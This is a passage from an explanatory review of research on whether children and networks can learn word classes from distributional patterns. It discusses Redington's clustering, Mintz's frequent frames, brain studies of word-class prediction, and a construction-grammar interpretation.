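The method started to work well at about a million words, or eight months of play at an hour a day. With 100,000 words it found almost nothing, and the German novel has fewer than half that many. The methods are too different for a direct comparison, but the novel's short length makes it more likely that much of the German network's grouping came from the spaCy vectors. Less text can be enough for an easier task. An earlier study by George Kiss, which included just 31 common words, separated nouns, verbs and adjectives using only 15,000 words of mothers' speech.

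The scores in the table depend on where Redington and colleagues cut the tree. They chose that point by hand, so they describe the results as an upper limit for this method. They also give a second set of overall scores for the full collection, with an accuracy of 0.72 and a completeness of 0.47. Both sets are far above chance, but the second is identical to the scores they report for using only the two preceding words, so they may have mixed up the two analyses.

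Nouns were the easiest class, with an accuracy of 0.90 compared with 0.43 for shuffled groups. Accuracy was 0.72 for verbs, compared with 0.25 for shuffled groups, and only 0.17 for adverbs, compared with 0.07. It was also low for function words such as conjunctions. Redington and colleagues explain that a noun usually has one of a few function words next to it, while a function word can have thousands of different nouns and verbs next to it. Children also seem to acquire nouns first and then verbs. But a child who relied on meaning would probably show the same order, since it is easier to see what "dog" refers to than what "think" does.

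Preceding words were more informative about a word's class than following words. A network that predicts the next word can group contexts by that word's class only if the preceding words indicate the class. In speech to children they evidently do, at least for the most common words.

Redington and colleagues also tested whether knowing one word class in advance would help their method find the others. They replaced every noun with the symbol NOUN and expected the results to improve, but the results became slightly worse. The same happened when they replaced all verbs or all function words. The differences between individual nouns apparently contain useful information. A child who knew one class in advance wouldn't necessarily learn the others faster, although there may be better ways to use that knowledge than treating all nouns alike.

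### Frames such as "you … it"

Pinker had warned that learning from word order would mislead children. A child who hears "John ate fish", "John ate rabbits" and "John can fish" might conclude that "John can rabbits" is correct. Mintz tested whether children could avoid such errors by attending to *frames*, which are pairs of words with exactly one word between them. In "you … it", for example, the middle word is nearly always a verb, such as "put", "see" or "want".

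Mintz analysed adults' speech to six children aged two and a half or younger. For each child, Mintz took the 45 most frequent frames and grouped the words that occurred in the same frame. The average accuracy was 0.98, compared with 0.46 for random groups of the same sizes. When Mintz counted pronouns separately from nouns, and auxiliaries and forms of "be" separately from other verbs, accuracy was still 0.91, compared with 0.27 for random groups.

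Completeness was only 0.07, because verbs were spread over many frames. In the speech to one child, Peter, Mintz merged groups that shared at least 20 percent of their words. Seventeen verb groups became one group of 261 words, 99.3 percent of them verbs. Counting each distinct word once, completeness for Peter rose from 0.07 to 0.91. The frames contained about 6 percent of the words in the children's input, but the words that appeared in them, counted wherever they occurred, made up about half of it.

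Frames may be less useful in other languages. In *"Frequent Frames" in German Child-Directed Speech*, Stumper, Bannard and colleagues (2011) call them a limited cue to word class in German, the language of the novel. Word order is freer in German than in English, and Redington and colleagues expected their own method to work best in languages with strict word order.

Frames also include the *following* word, which a network has not yet read when it predicts the next word. After "you", the next word could be "put", "are" or "really". Mintz's high accuracy therefore shows how much information the two neighbouring words contain together, not how well a child or a network could predict the class of the next word.

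Mintz considers these results compatible with innate grammar. A grammatical category is more than a cluster, because knowing that a word is a verb includes knowing how it combines with noun phrases. Mintz suggests that children might first group words by their frames and then attach innate labels to the groups, letting universal grammar supply the grammatical properties of each class. They could recognize the noun group because it contains words for objects they can see, and the verb group because its members take nouns as subjects and objects. A network that groups words by class would support the first step of this account without contradicting the second.

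### Do people predict word classes?

The third step of the argument assumes that the brain predicts words in a way that could produce word classes. In *A hierarchy of linguistic predictions during natural language comprehension*, Heilbron, Armeni and colleagues (2022) tested whether listeners' brains respond to unexpected word classes. They analysed an hour of electrical recordings (EEG) from 19 people and nine hours of magnetic recordings (MEG) from three others, all listening to audiobooks.

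They used GPT-2 to estimate how likely each word was in its context, and explicitly not as a model of how people process language. To predict the next word's class, they tagged the possible next words by class and added up the probabilities for each class. This let them measure how surprising the actual word's class was separately from how surprising the word itself was.

Suppose that after "she opened the", nouns have a total probability of 0.85 and adjectives 0.10. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability, as in the training penalty for language models.

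| Next word | Probability of the word | Surprise at the word | Surprise at its class |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| hatch | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| old | 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

In this invented example, "hatch" is the most surprising word, but "old" has the most surprising class. If the brain responded only to how likely each word was, the last column wouldn't help to explain brain activity.

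In all three people with magnetic recordings, surprise at the word class explained some brain activity that surprise at the word, its meaning, its speech sounds and several other factors didn't. The effect was concentrated in parts of the temporal lobe that earlier research had linked to grammar. The recordings from the 19 other listeners also showed an early response to unexpected word classes.

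*Hierarchical structure guides rapid linguistic predictions during naturalistic listening* (Brennan and Hale, 2019), a separate EEG study of people listening to a story, compared three models that predict the next word's class. Predictions based on the sentence's phrase structure helped explain brain responses even after accounting for predictions based only on the sequence of words. If the brain uses phrase structure to predict word classes, a network that relies mostly on the last word or two would be a poor model of it, even if its activation vectors formed the right groups.

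Both studies support the idea that people expect certain word classes, but neither shows how they acquired those classes. Adults would be surprised by an adjective where a noun was likely even if their word classes were innate. To support the third step directly, researchers would have to show that children make predictions before they have word classes, or that children who predict better learn the classes sooner.

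### Word classes as compressed memories

Immertreu and colleagues take the usage-based view further by drawing on construction grammar, which describes a language as a large collection of *constructions*, patterns that pair a form with a meaning. The linguist Adele Goldberg describes constructions as clusters of partial memories, which form as people hear many similar phrases, forget most of the details and keep what the phrases have in common. A word class would then be a group of words that people have heard in similar patterns, with no sharp boundary and no separate definition in the mind.

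Immertreu and colleagues see their clusters as such compressed memories, which keep more detail as the number of clusters increases. On this reading, the category "adjective" belongs to one level of detail among many. Three clusters give roughly nouns, verbs and adjectives. With 30, the adjectives split into groups such as "first, second, third" and "large, small, larger". With 120, titles for people form their own group, often followed by a preposition such as "of" or by a first name.

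They also suggest that the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, might learn both places and word classes. Some neuroscientists think it represents places partly by where an animal is likely to go next, and the Wikipedia network represents words in much the same way, partly by what is likely to come next. However, the study contains no brain recordings, and this similarity is weak evidence that the hippocampus learns word classes.

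A more specific problem for the constructionist reading is that the network doesn't store anything like a memory of a phrase. If constructions are clusters of remembered uses, each point in the analysis should be one use of a word, but here each point is a word with all its uses merged. Words that are followed by similar words would also cluster together if people had innate word classes and used them when speaking.

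The researchers chose the number of clusters, so finding finer groups doesn't by itself show that speakers store constructions at each level. And because the network learned from text alone, it can provide evidence only about the form of a construction. Testing whether its groups also match what speakers mean by those patterns would require evidence from people, such as whether they interpret an invented word differently when it appears in place of a title than in place of a first name.
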